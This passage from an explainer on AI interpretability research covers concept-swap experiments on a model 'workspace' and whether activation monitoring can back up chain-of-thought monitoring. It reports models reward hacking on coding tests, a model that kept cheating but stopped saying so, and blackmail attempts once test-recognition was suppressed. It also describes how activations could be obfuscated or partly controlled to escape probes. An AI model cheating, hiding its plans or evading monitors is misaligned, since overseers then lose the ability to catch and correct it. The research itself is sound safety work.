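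The evidence comes mainly from swapping one concept for another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without writing the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

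Swapping only the workspace part of a concept's representation changed the answer in 61 percent of cases, and swapping only the rest changed it in 28 percent. Blocking the concept from re-entering the workspace at later layers reduced the second figure to 6 percent. So although most of a concept's representation lies outside the workspace, almost all of its effect on these answers passed through the workspace.

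A test with a rhyme gave the same result for planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens returned "fight" before Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The replacement changed the rhyme and the word before it, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

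If every harmful plan had to pass through the workspace, a monitor would only need to watch one fairly small place. A plan might also be too large to fit there. When Sonnet read lists of unrelated words, only about six were readable at any one point, and the model had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. Suppressing the workspace reduced two-step reasoning performance to close to zero, but it hurt performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its working. Written text can apparently replace some of the workspace's function, as the necessity argument would predict for plans too large to fit in the workspace.

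But not everything passes through the workspace. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the workspace, and the researchers warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour could too. This exception is serious because reinforcement learning gives a model a lot of practice at whatever earns reward, including cheating on coding tests.

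One experiment suggests that such practice doesn't always remove the evidence. The researchers examined a model trained first on documents about reward hacks and then on coding tasks where it could use them. On ordinary coding requests, the lens returned words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the response, more often after the coding tasks than before. Later safety training weakened this signal, although the model still misbehaved on some agentic coding tasks.

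The researchers chose the list of suspicious words in advance, and a word like "fake" would be a problem for a monitor using such a list. The lens returned it when a model was about to invent a software bug, when a model recognised that some search results were a trick, and when it suspected that a blackmail scenario was staged. In the bug case the word apparently described what the model was about to do, but in the other two it described what the model was reading. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so its output doesn't separate "I will fake this" from "this is fake". The monitor may be able to resolve the ambiguity from the surrounding text, but it would then be relying on text again.

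### Whether this replaces the assurance from written reasoning

According to the necessity argument, a model can't carry out certain plans without leaving something readable. Activation monitoring would offer the same assurance only if the plan had to pass through representations that a tool can read, the tool could recognise it, and the model couldn't keep it out of those representations. The workspace results partly support the first condition, for flexible reasoning. The ambiguous readouts show that current tools are far from meeting the second.

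Models also have some control over what the lens can read. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared much less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. This control is poor, but so was control over written reasoning until it rose sharply in GPT-6 Astra. Training could also make activations harder to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that attacks can obfuscate the activations that probes read, and they leave open whether latent states would still reveal the use of a hint under reinforcement learning. A developer who penalised a model whenever a probe flagged it might repeat the result of Baker and colleagues, whose model kept cheating but stopped saying so.

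Activation monitoring therefore adds a second imperfect signal, but it doesn't restore the assurance that latent planning takes away from chain-of-thought and output monitoring. A clean readout is some evidence that a model isn't planning something harmful, but nobody has measured how strong that evidence is for a frontier model's real plans.

A second monitor can still help a lot if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a CoT monitor catches 60 of 100 cheats and a probe catches 70. If their failures are independent, only 12 cheats get past both. But if the probe catches the same 60 and just ten others, 30 get through. This kind of overlap is more likely if developers use the CoT monitor to label the probe's training examples, because the probe then learns from cheats that the model wrote about. Labeling examples by what the code does would avoid this.

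Access to a model's weights also allows experiments that no text monitor can run. In the staged blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the concepts linked to recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model's full text would have shown that it suspected a test, but not that its good behaviour partly depended on that suspicion.

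Without a developer's help, outsiders can read activations only in models whose weights are public. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, which anyone can apply to an open model but not to Claude. The organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra had only partial access even to its written reasoning. To use activations as evidence about a closed model, outsiders would need the developer to give them access to its internals or to run the tools and report the results.
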